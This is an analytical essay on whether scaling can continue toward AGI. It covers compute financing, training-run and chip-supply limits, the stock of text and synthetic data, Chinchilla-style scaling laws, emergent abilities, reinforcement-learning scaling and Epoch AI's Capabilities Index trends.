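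The largest cloud companies have mostly paid for their data centres out of earnings, but they will soon have to borrow more of the money. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* (2026) argues that lenders are willing to fund AI compute. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure programme, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors have since committed nearly $50 billion of debt. About $34.5 billion of it pays for chips. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, has agreed to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. The main part of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%. Google supports the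 data centre loans in a similar way.

This is good evidence that a leading laboratory can borrow tens of billions of dollars against revenue it doesn't yet have, but weaker evidence that one could borrow trillions. Most of the lending relied on guarantees from two large suppliers, and few companies have strong enough credit to give them. The Information, a technology news publication, instead calls capital the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of up to $50 billion per gigawatt, and puts the cost of meeting projected demand by 2030 at about $7 trillion. Its report drew on a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which are much smaller than Google. Financing could easily become a problem for such companies before it does for Anthropic.

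### Longer runs and larger clusters

Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute, but Epoch AI finds that beyond about nine months, the cost of being stuck with older chips and methods outweighs the benefit of more computing time. If methods improve threefold a year and hardware per dollar improves 1.35-fold, the best run length in years is:

1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 0.72

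The longest worthwhile training run is an estimated 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If frontier runs keep lengthening at their current rate, they will reach that limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Faster progress shortens the limit. If methods improved sixfold a year, the best length would be under six months, so AI that sped up AI research would also make long runs less worthwhile.

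Once runs stop getting longer, compute will grow about 3.6 times a year unless developers add chips faster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems had grown 2.5 times a year since 2019, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has grown faster since August 2024, doubling every seven months, but this rate of 3.3 times a year is still well below 5.

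For now, though, there is enough hardware for another year of the trend. The largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so at 40% utilisation the site could perform about 2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP in nine months, 56 times the compute used to train Grok 4. A run that began in November 2026 would finish in August 2027 with about twice the compute that the fivefold trend predicts for that date. However, SpaceX shares the site with other users and may have better uses for it.

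Developers can also train one model across several sites. The sites must exchange updates after every batch of training data, so the time light takes to travel through fibre-optic cable limits the number of updates in a run. Epoch AI considered an 11,000-kilometre loop joining the main US data centre hubs. Each update would need two trips round the loop, which would take 110 milliseconds, so a 300-day run could make about 240 million updates. With 60 million tokens in a batch, that would be enough for 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Network capacity is a tighter limit. Sending each update for a model of 16 trillion parameters through one current switch would take about five seconds, which would cap the run at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. But developers can add cables and switches at a small cost compared with the chips.

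Delays inside a data centre also limit training. A transformer processes its layers in order, and the chips must exchange results several times per layer. Larger models have more layers and need more batches, so the total delay grows even if chips are plentiful. With today's network designs, this becomes a barrier somewhere above 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If the fivefold trend continues, the largest run would reach that size at about the end of 2030.

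### When one run outgrows the chip supply

If the computing used by the largest training run grows fivefold each year and the world's supply grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of the supply doubles every year. Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to about 28,000 H100s running for a year. The world had roughly 11 or 12 million H100-equivalents in mid-2025, so Grok 4 used about 0.25% of the computing they could supply in a year. If that share doubled every year, it would reach 1% in 2027, 4% in 2029, 16% in 2031 and 64% in 2033. By 2034 a single run would need more computing than all the world's AI chips could supply in a year.

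The trend would have to end sooner than that. A nine-month run on 26% of the world's chips would use about a fifth of the world's computing for a year, and the fivefold trend reaches that level in late 2031. The starting share is uncertain, but because the share doubles each year, errors in it have a limited effect on the date. If an undisclosed run in 2025 was four times as large as Grok 4, the trend would reach that level only two years earlier.

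A developer also needs chips for experiments and customers, so its total supply may run short first. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, cloud customers and other uses, such as choosing what people see on Instagram. OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore grow faster than the industry for a while by taking over capacity from others. Anthropic has already rented a whole data centre from xAI, a competitor.

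In an example from Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20% of world compute in 2026 and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in 2.5 years and reaches about 80% within five. But the world total won't keep tripling if sales grow only 2.5 times a year. If the world total also grows 2.5 times a year, the two companies reach 80% in about three years, in 2029.

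After that, their compute can grow only as fast as total production. For compute to keep quadrupling each year, spending would then have to grow about 2.7-fold a year, even with better chips. It would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI concludes that this would be possible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

Progress would continue during a slowdown, because even with flat spending, companies would add chips every year and the chips would improve. Epoch AI is more optimistic about the timing in *AI in 2030*, which argues that the main trends can feasibly continue until 2030 and lists investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons for a slowdown. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, expects training compute to grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. At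 that rate, another increase as large as the one in the roughly six years after ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years.

This sets a rough deadline for the claim that scale is enough to reach AGI. Developers can probably increase compute to about 300 to 1,000 times Grok 4's at roughly the current pace. If AGI needs much more than that, scale might still get there, but it could take decades unless AI generates enough money to fund its own expansion first.

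### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024), by a team at Epoch AI, gives the standard estimate of the stock of public text written by people, which is about 300 trillion tokens after adjusting for quality and repeated use. The team expected developers to have used all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. The largest training sets known in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens.

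To find out how large a run this allows, Epoch AI used a rule from DeepMind's 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla: for the best result from a given amount of compute, train on about 20 tokens per parameter. With the number of parameters set to a twentieth of the number of tokens, the formula 6 × parameters × tokens becomes:

training compute ≈ 0.3 × tokens²

A stock of 300 trillion tokens would support a training run of 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which the fivefold annual trend reaches in early 2028. The 500 trillion tokens that Epoch AI estimated for the whole indexed web would support 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which the trend reaches in the second half of 2028. The compute that data can support grows with the square of the amount of data, so two-thirds more data supports about 2.8 times as much compute. With compute growing fivefold a year, that delays the problem by only about eight months.

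Developers don't have to follow the 20-token rule. Many train smaller models on more text because small models are cheaper to run, and this uses up the stock sooner. When text runs short, they can train larger models on the same text, which still lowers loss but less efficiently. The calculation applies only to pretraining and not to reinforcement learning, which needs good tasks more than web pages.

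### Counting images, video and sound as tokens

The internet holds roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, according to Epoch AI. The number of tokens they would yield depends on how tightly a model can compress them. Meta's Chameleon model cuts an image into 1,024 tokens. A newer method needs only 32, each chosen from a vocabulary of 2,048. Choosing one of 2,048 options takes 11 bits, while a typical text token, chosen from about 65,000, takes 16. So 32 image tokens carry as much information as 32 × 11/16, or 22, text tokens.

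Epoch AI's central guess is 22 tokens per image or second of video, for a total of about 440 trillion tokens. Its full range is 2 to 290 tokens, so the total could be anywhere from 40 trillion to 5,800 trillion. Sound adds less, perhaps 50 to 100 trillion tokens, because much of it accompanies video or repeats speech that also exists as text.

Epoch AI wrote that images and video might each contribute as much data as text, which would allow training runs ten times larger. Its own central figures imply a smaller gain, because adding 440 trillion tokens of images and video to 500 trillion tokens of text allows a run only about 3.5 times larger. That is about nine months of growth at fivefold a year. Both estimates assume that a token of video is as useful as a token of text. If models learn little about language or reasoning from images and video, the extra tokens do much less to relieve a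 shortage of text.

### Repeated and synthetic data

The simplest response to a shortage of text is to train on the same text more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that up to four passes over the same data work almost as well as fresh data, after which the benefit fades. But Epoch AI's central estimate already includes about five passes, which offset the loss from discarding four-fifths of web text as too low in quality, so the gain from ordinary repetition can't be counted again.

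Better methods might get more out of each token. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (2025), Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens with no limit on compute. Adding passes and parameters, as is usual, eventually made the models worse because they fitted the training text too closely. Penalizing large weights much more heavily and averaging the predictions of several separately trained models fixed this. The researchers estimated that the combination could match the standard approach with about a fifth of the data. By the formula above, using data five times as efficiently would allow a run 25 times larger. But their dataset was about a millionth the size of the stock of public text, so the saving may not carry over to frontier models.

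Developers can also use models to write new training data. Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models to see when this helps. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than those trained on ordinary text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster, and training only on textbook-style synthetic text did worse in many areas. In these experiments, synthetic data supplemented human writing but did not replace it.

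The compute needed to generate training data is probably not the main obstacle to using it. Epoch AI considered a case in which an existing model writes the data for a successor trained with ten times as much compute. To write text good enough for the successor, the older model reasons step by step, which takes ten times as much compute as running it normally. Generating the data then takes about as much compute as training on it, so the total doubles. If compute grows fivefold a year, that doubling takes about five months.

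Ensuring the quality of model-generated data is harder than producing it. Models trained too heavily on other models' output can get worse, and filtering that output helps only if there is a way to tell good from bad. In programming and mathematics, a computer can often run the code or check the proof. There is no such test for an essay on history, so another model usually grades it, and that model may make the same mistakes as the one that wrote it.

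## What controlled experiments show about scale and prediction error

In controlled experiments, a language model's prediction error, or loss, falls smoothly as researchers add parameters, data and compute, so they can often predict a larger model's loss from smaller ones. This is good evidence that more compute and data keep lowering loss, at least over the range researchers have tested. But each further reduction takes more compute and data than the last, and researchers can use these curves to predict loss much better than what a model will be able to do.

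### Many small models and one curve

A scaling experiment consists of dozens or hundreds of training runs that differ mainly in model size and amount of training text. Researchers measure each model's loss on text it has not seen and fit a curve to the results. They use the curve to predict the loss of a larger model and, if they can afford it, train that model to check the prediction. Researchers can't isolate the effect of scale in this way using Epoch AI's records of released models, because those models also differ in data, design and training methods.

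Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, they reported that loss followed a power law. Each tenfold increase in compute lowered loss by about 11%, and each doubling of the number of parameters lowered it by 5%. The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude.

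The network's proportions had little effect on its loss. A transformer with 6 wide layers came within 3% of one with 48 narrower layers. The type of network mattered more. LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time, matched transformers on the first tokens of a passage but did worse on later ones. This counts somewhat against Gwern's suspicion that older designs would have worked with enough compute, although the experiments covered only small models.

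### How to divide a compute budget

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute into model size. With ten times the compute, they said, the model should be 5.5 times as large but train on only 1.8 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that larger models need fewer tokens to reach a given loss. Developers broadly followed the recommendation. DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, trained on only about 300 billion tokens, as many as the much smaller GPT-3.

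DeepMind then studied the question with more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) chose nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. An intermediate size was best for each budget, because smaller models couldn't make full use of the text and larger ones were trained on too little of it. As budgets grew, the best numbers of parameters and tokens grew at about the same rate, so ten times the compute called for roughly 3.2 times as many of each.

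The team checked this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four.

Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams disagreed partly because of the learning rate, which sets how much training adjusts the weights at each step. Developers usually lower it gradually during training so that the last adjustments are small. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for models trained on different amounts of text. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this made shorter training runs look worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length, and contributed to the mistaken conclusion that model size should grow faster than data.

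Small models also make such experiments harder to get right. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 million to 268 million parameters under many combinations of training settings. With only four combinations at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 the law was visible, and with 256 it was accurate. Researchers who find no scaling law in small models may therefore just not have tuned them well enough.

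Both teams found that loss fell as compute grew, but they disagreed about how to use the compute. Getting this wrong mattered, because a developer who had only made models larger would have got much less from the same hardware.

### The formula and a worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is that from limited training data. A and B set how large these two terms are, while the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

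Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that DeepMind had fitted this formula badly. They didn't have the original data, so they reconstructed 240 results from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. DeepMind's version of the formula implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind used 20 to train Chinchilla. DeepMind also reported a range for one result that was so narrow that justifying it would have required about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind probably had fewer than 500. DeepMind's researchers confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early.

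Epoch AI's corrected fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with DeepMind's other two methods. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) extracted the data from the chart again and also found the wider range that Epoch AI reported. It confirmed that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate.

With Epoch AI's values, the formula becomes:

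L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The model's limited size and limited data each add 0.36 to the loss floor, so its loss is 2.53. The table shows how loss changes as compute grows and the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays at 20. The last column converts each loss into the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same loss.

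| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Loss above the floor | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.53 | 0.71 | 12.6 |
| 10× | 3.2 billion | 63 billion | 2.29 | 0.47 | 9.9 |
| 100× | 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.13 | 0.31 | 8.4 |
| 1,000× | 32 billion | 630 billion | 2.03 | 0.21 | 7.6 |
| 10,000× | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.96 | 0.14 | 7.1 |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by 0.24 and the second by 0.16. Each removes about a third of the remaining loss above the floor, so each further tenfold increase lowers loss by less. The floor of 1.82 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about six equally likely tokens. It applies only to DeepMind's data and its way of splitting text into tokens. More predictable text, such as computer code, would have a lower floor.

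### Is this good scaling or bad scaling?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues that the scaling laws are much less impressive than their reputation. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, he points out that Kaplan's charts give a small improvement in loss as much space as an enormous increase in compute. Loss in those charts is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05, so halving it from 6 to 3 takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much compute. Ord told 80,000 Hours that developers had achieved one such halving, that the next would take another million-fold increase, and that a third was probably out of reach.

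His arithmetic is right, but he treats all of the loss as error that a better model could remove. Kaplan's formula has no floor below which the loss cannot fall. In Epoch AI's version of the Chinchilla formula, which has one, halving the loss *above the floor* takes about 49 times as much compute. If compute grows by a factor of five a year, it increases that much in less than two and a half years. This is still expensive, but developers can do it more than once.

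Kaplan and colleagues suggested that even a slight reduction in loss near the floor might bring a large qualitative gain in ability. Gwern makes the same point with the example of matching "she" to the right character. Neither argument shows that the last small reductions will bring important abilities, because some of them might come from better guesses about spelling or punctuation.

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) attributes the influence of scaling laws to their reliability over many orders of magnitude rather than the size of their exponents. Reliable curves let a developer predict the result of an expensive run from cheap ones. Ord accepts this, and calls the laws proof of "poor but predictable scaling". He also grants that the economic value of AI may grow much faster than its technical scores, which could justify the cost. But he thinks the inefficiency suggests that better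 methods may exist, because people become generally intelligent without reading the whole internet. If he is right, scale could still be enough to reach AGI, but it might be a very expensive way to get there.

### Why the curves are less certain at frontier scale

A curve can fit the experiments closely and still predict the loss of much larger models poorly. DeepMind's original fit and Epoch AI's correction came from the same set of experiments, and both give a loss of 2.53 for the model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. For a pretraining run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimated total for Grok 4, Epoch AI's version gives 1.86 and DeepMind's gives 1.77. DeepMind's prediction is below the lowest loss that Epoch AI's version allows at any scale.

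The floor is the hardest part to estimate, because every model in the experiments has a loss well above it. Epoch AI's estimate has a standard error of 0.03. Its fit predicts that loss would fall by about the same amount if compute rose from Grok 4's level to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030.

Lourie and colleagues ran into the same problem in their 2026 experiments. They fitted the law several times, each time to a different sample of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, mainly because their floors differed. Uncertainty about the floor also affected a comparison of two transformer designs, one that normalises signals before each part of a layer and one that does so afterwards. The first did better at every size the team could compare reliably. The second would eventually overtake it if each design had its own floor,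 but not if they shared one, and the team couldn't tell from the data which assumption was right.

Kaplan's team knew that their curves had to break down, because above about 9 × 10²³ FLOP the compute law predicted a lower loss than the data law allowed. They conjectured that language models might reach their best possible performance at about that point, but warned that the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. GPT-4 later used about 24 times as much compute, and models have kept improving since. The predicted limit came partly from the assumption that data would grow slowly, and Chinchilla's training method uses far more data.

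That recipe depends on a constant supply of new text, because Hoffmann and colleagues never used the same text twice. Their experiments don't show how well the formula would hold once new text runs short.

The controlled experiments also used far less compute than today's frontier models. Chinchilla used less than 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and Grok 4 used almost 900 times as much. Companies have measured loss on bigger runs, but outsiders would have more reason to trust the curves at that scale if a theory explained why loss follows them. Kaplan and colleagues had no such theory, and wrote that without one it was hard to know when to trust the scaling laws.

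### From lower loss to better answers

Even a perfect prediction of a model's loss would not show what the model could do. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, results were too noisy to predict, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, rose and fell, or got worse.

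The text researchers use to measure loss can also change the result. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared how well models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, answered questions about a conversation. When they measured loss on C4, the models trained on RedPajama reached good scores sooner. When they measured it on computer code, the models trained on C4 did.

Some of the irregularity comes from how researchers run the tests. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one group of models showed no trend, but those models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal one. A second group with a wider range improved more clearly. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that a simple power law in training compute describes benchmark accuracy well if the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. The 39% figure is therefore a good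 reason for caution about common practice, but it doesn't mean that the other 61% of abilities are inherently unpredictable.

Loss and ability are linked more reliably when the training data stays the same. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which models with the same loss had about the same abilities, even if they differed in size or architecture. This supports the scale claim because it suggests that a developer can get the same abilities from better methods or from more compute. But a developer can't use this finding to predict which abilities a new, lower loss will bring.

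Equal loss no longer reliably means equal ability when the training data changes, such as when video is added to a text model's training. Post-training also weakens the link between loss and ability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points to evidence that models trained with similar amounts of compute can perform very differently after post-training, because it often brings out abilities that pretraining left hidden.

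### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported that large models had "emergent" abilities that smaller ones lacked and that seemed to appear unpredictably. If so, another increase in scale might enable models to do a task that today's models fail completely, but nobody could be sure that it would. As *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes, researchers have also used "emergent" for any ability that a model was not explicitly trained to have, and such an ability can develop gradually.

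Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many sudden jumps were a "mirage" produced by the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a model must get all ten digits of an answer right, and its mistakes on different digits are independent. If it gets each digit right 50% of the time, it gets the whole answer right about once in 1,000 attempts. At 80% per digit it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. The underlying skill improves steadily, but a chart of correct answers stays near zero and then shoots up. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends replacing pass-or-fail scores with continuous ones, where possible, before concluding that an ability is emergent.

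Better scoring doesn't remove every jump in performance. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Du and colleagues found that even with continuous scores, performance on some tasks didn't visibly improve until loss fell below a certain level.

Chance may explain other jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models several times from different random starting points, on tasks that tested them with longer inputs than they had seen in training. At some sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that had learned the general rule and those that had not. A researcher who trained only one model at each size could see either a smooth rise or a sudden jump, depending on the starting points.

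Supporters of the scale claim can draw on either side of the dispute over sudden jumps in ability. If the jumps are an artifact of how ability is measured, better measurements might show that models are making progress on tasks they still fail. If the jumps are real, today's failures are weaker evidence of a permanent limit. But neither view is a reason to expect any particular missing ability to appear.

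### Reinforcement learning has a ceiling that methods can move

Scaling experiments on reinforcement learning are newer and much less extensive. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of computing on Nvidia GB200 chips, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. At regular intervals, they tested it on 1,000 problems held out of training, with 16 attempts at each, and recorded how often it succeeded.

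The success rate followed an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of compute:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^k)

R₀ is the success rate before RL, R_max is the ceiling, and C is the compute spent on RL. C_mid is the compute that brings half of the possible gain, and k sets how steep the curve is. For example, suppose a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with C_mid at 10,000 hours and k at 1. After 10,000 hours, it solves 40% of the problems. Ten times as much training brings it to 56%, but another tenfold increase adds only about three percentage points.

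The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of their longest run, and its forecast for 100,000 hours was close to the actual result. However, this tested the curve over only a factor of two in compute, while pretraining laws have held over many orders of magnitude.

Pretraining loss also has a limit, set mainly by the unpredictability of the text, whereas the RL ceiling depends on the model and the training method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, and a larger model had a higher ceiling. Some methods that looked better with a little compute did worse with a lot. These results count against the idea that a developer can take any RL method and run it for longer. They fit the weaker version of the scale claim better, since the improvements came from ordinary engineering. The formula assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of problems,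 so its ceiling doesn't limit what RL could achieve if both kept growing. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size grows predictably with RL compute.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord argues that RL takes a lot of compute to improve a model. Using published results for OpenAI's reasoning models, he estimates that RL compute must grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much compute to answer questions. RL compute could grow that quickly at first because developers had used so little of it, but he expects such increases to become impractical soon. Epoch AI's *how persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that this estimate rests on little data and that RL has probably become much more efficient since those models. It also argues that RL lets models do some tasks that they previously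 couldn't do with any amount of extra thinking.

Experiments on smaller models partly support that last argument. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train two open models on 48,000 mathematics problems. The training made the models more likely to solve a problem at the first attempt, but often less likely to solve it at least once in 1,024 attempts. It seemed to make them use a few strategies more often and drop others that occasionally worked. On a planning task called BoxNet, though, one model's success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% at the first attempt and from 34% to 51% over 1,024 attempts. The model may have learned a new strategy, but RL can also produce such gains by making a very rare strategy common enough to show up.

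Cheng and colleagues also showed mathematically that two curves can approximate the effect of RL compute over a limited range: an S-curve, which has a ceiling, and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which has none. In their tests, how accurately such curves predicted results later in training varied with the training problems and the subject of the test.

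## What Epoch's capability index measures and how fast it has risen

Epoch AI combines models' results on dozens of benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. The best score among reasoning models has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with about 6 points a year for earlier models. This rise is good evidence that AI has become more capable as well as better at prediction. It is weaker evidence that the capability is general, because the tests lean towards programming and mathematics and nobody can say how much ability a point represents.

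### From many test scores to one number

A benchmark can show which of two models is better only if both get some of it right and some of it wrong. Very weak models all score near 0% and very strong ones near 100%. Models improve so fast that few benchmarks stay informative for long.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by linking benchmarks of different difficulty. Google DeepMind funded the work, and two of its researchers took part. The method assumes that each model has a single capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, on the same scale. The expected score is:

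score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. As capability rises, the score follows an S-curve from near 0% to near 100%. Each benchmark has its own slope, a, which sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose two models take two benchmarks, with these invented results:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 5% |
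| Model B | 88% | 27% |

The scale needs two fixed points, as Celsius uses the freezing and boiling points of water. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so this example gives model A 130 and model B 150. The calculation is easier with the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate, because they equal a(C − D) in the formula. On the easy benchmark, the log-odds rise from 0 for A to 2 for B over 20 points, so the slope is 0.1. The difficulty is 130, the same as A's capability, because A scores exactly half. On the hard benchmark, the log-odds are −2.9 for A and −1.0 for B, which gives a slope of about 0.1 again and a difficulty of about 160.

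Suppose a third model takes only the hard benchmark and scores 73%. The log-odds of that score are 1, so the model is rated 170, 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty. The formula predicts that it would score 98% on the easy benchmark. A model rated 190 would score 99.8% there, so scores on the easy benchmark alone would barely distinguish the two models.

A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores match the actual ones as closely as possible. Ho and colleagues estimated 253 unknown numbers this way from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with fewer than four scores. A single capability number for each model predicted results fairly well, accounting on average for 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results.

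A new result can change old scores because the fit estimates all scores together. The Decoder reported in July 2026 that Epoch AI had scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 159 and Claude Fable 5 at 161. By September the scores had risen to 161.6 and 162.5, so a gap of a point or two between models means little.

### The trend since GPT-4

Epoch AI fits one line to the reasoning models that set a record when they came out and another to the earlier record-setters. These are some of the models behind the two lines, with scores from 1 September 2026:

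| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1 to 128.9 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9 to 139.4 |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (reasoning) | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
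| Claude Fable 5 (reasoning) | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The end points give roughly the same two rates. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the score rose by 11.4 points in just under two years, or 5.8 a year. From o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, it rose by 25.8 points in 21 months, or nearly 15 a year.

No model released in July or August 2026 beat Fable 5, while the trend line climbed to 165. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then scored 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Astra's score is close to the trend line, which passes 166 in late September. According to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the current leaders are those two models' successors.

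The line for reasoning models mostly reflects OpenAI's models, which account for 10 of its 13 record-setters. Google DeepMind made two and Anthropic one. Several of OpenAI's records also belong to "Pro" versions, which use more computation on each answer. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 and the ordinary GPT-5.5 158.7, a difference of about ten weeks of progress at the current rate. The index doesn't adjust for what an answer costs, so some of the rise comes from using more computation per answer.

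### When the speed-up began

An earlier Epoch AI analysis gave different rates, with the index rising about 8 points a year before the change and about 15 after it. It dated the change to 8 April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

Much of the difference comes from how Epoch AI fitted the lines. The newer analysis fits a separate line to each type of model, so its two lines don't have to meet. In September 2024 the reasoning line starts almost 5 points above the other. The older analysis fitted one continuous line with a single bend, placed at the date that gave the best fit. Because a continuous line can't jump, it has to bend early to reach the higher scores. If the two newer lines are extended backwards, they cross around February 2024, not far from the older estimate.

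The older analysis also starts in December 2021, when the best score was rising quickly, from 104 for DeepMind's Gopher to 119 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in about three months. This helps explain why the earlier rate was 8 and not 6. However, scores from that period are very uncertain. Gopher's 90% interval runs from 82 to 110.

Both analyses find that the pace of progress roughly doubled, but the earlier, lower rate depends heavily on one flat year. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and no later model has led for much more than three months. Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024 by only 0.3 points. Over the following year, the record for models without reasoning rose about 11 points, from 126.5 to 137.6, so these models were already improving at nearly the later pace before reasoning models took the lead. GPT-4 may have been an unusually large step that rivals needed a year to match, in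 which case the contrast between 6 and 14 points a year exaggerates how much reasoning models changed the pace. But the interval around GPT-4's score is more than 9 points wide, and if its true score was near the bottom of that range, 2023 wasn't flat.

### Three measures sped up and one did not

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a speed-up in four measures. One was the ECI, and another was the length of software task that models can complete, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The researchers built the other two themselves, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML, a test in which models write code to solve unusual machine learning problems.

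They fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. They tested each curve by fitting it to the earlier data only and checking how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the test. For the ECI, METR's measure and the mathematics index, the best predictor was a pair of separate lines, in which reasoning models make a one-off jump and then improve two to three times as fast as earlier models.

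Several curves that keep getting steeper fit the data almost as well as two straight lines. The data therefore show that progress sped up, but not whether it did so once or is still speeding up. The difference matters a lot for AGI forecasts, because the two straight lines imply a gain of 14 points in each of the next two years, while a steepening curve implies gains that grow every year.

The three measures also aren't three independent pieces of evidence. FrontierMath, for example, counts towards both the ECI and the mathematics index.

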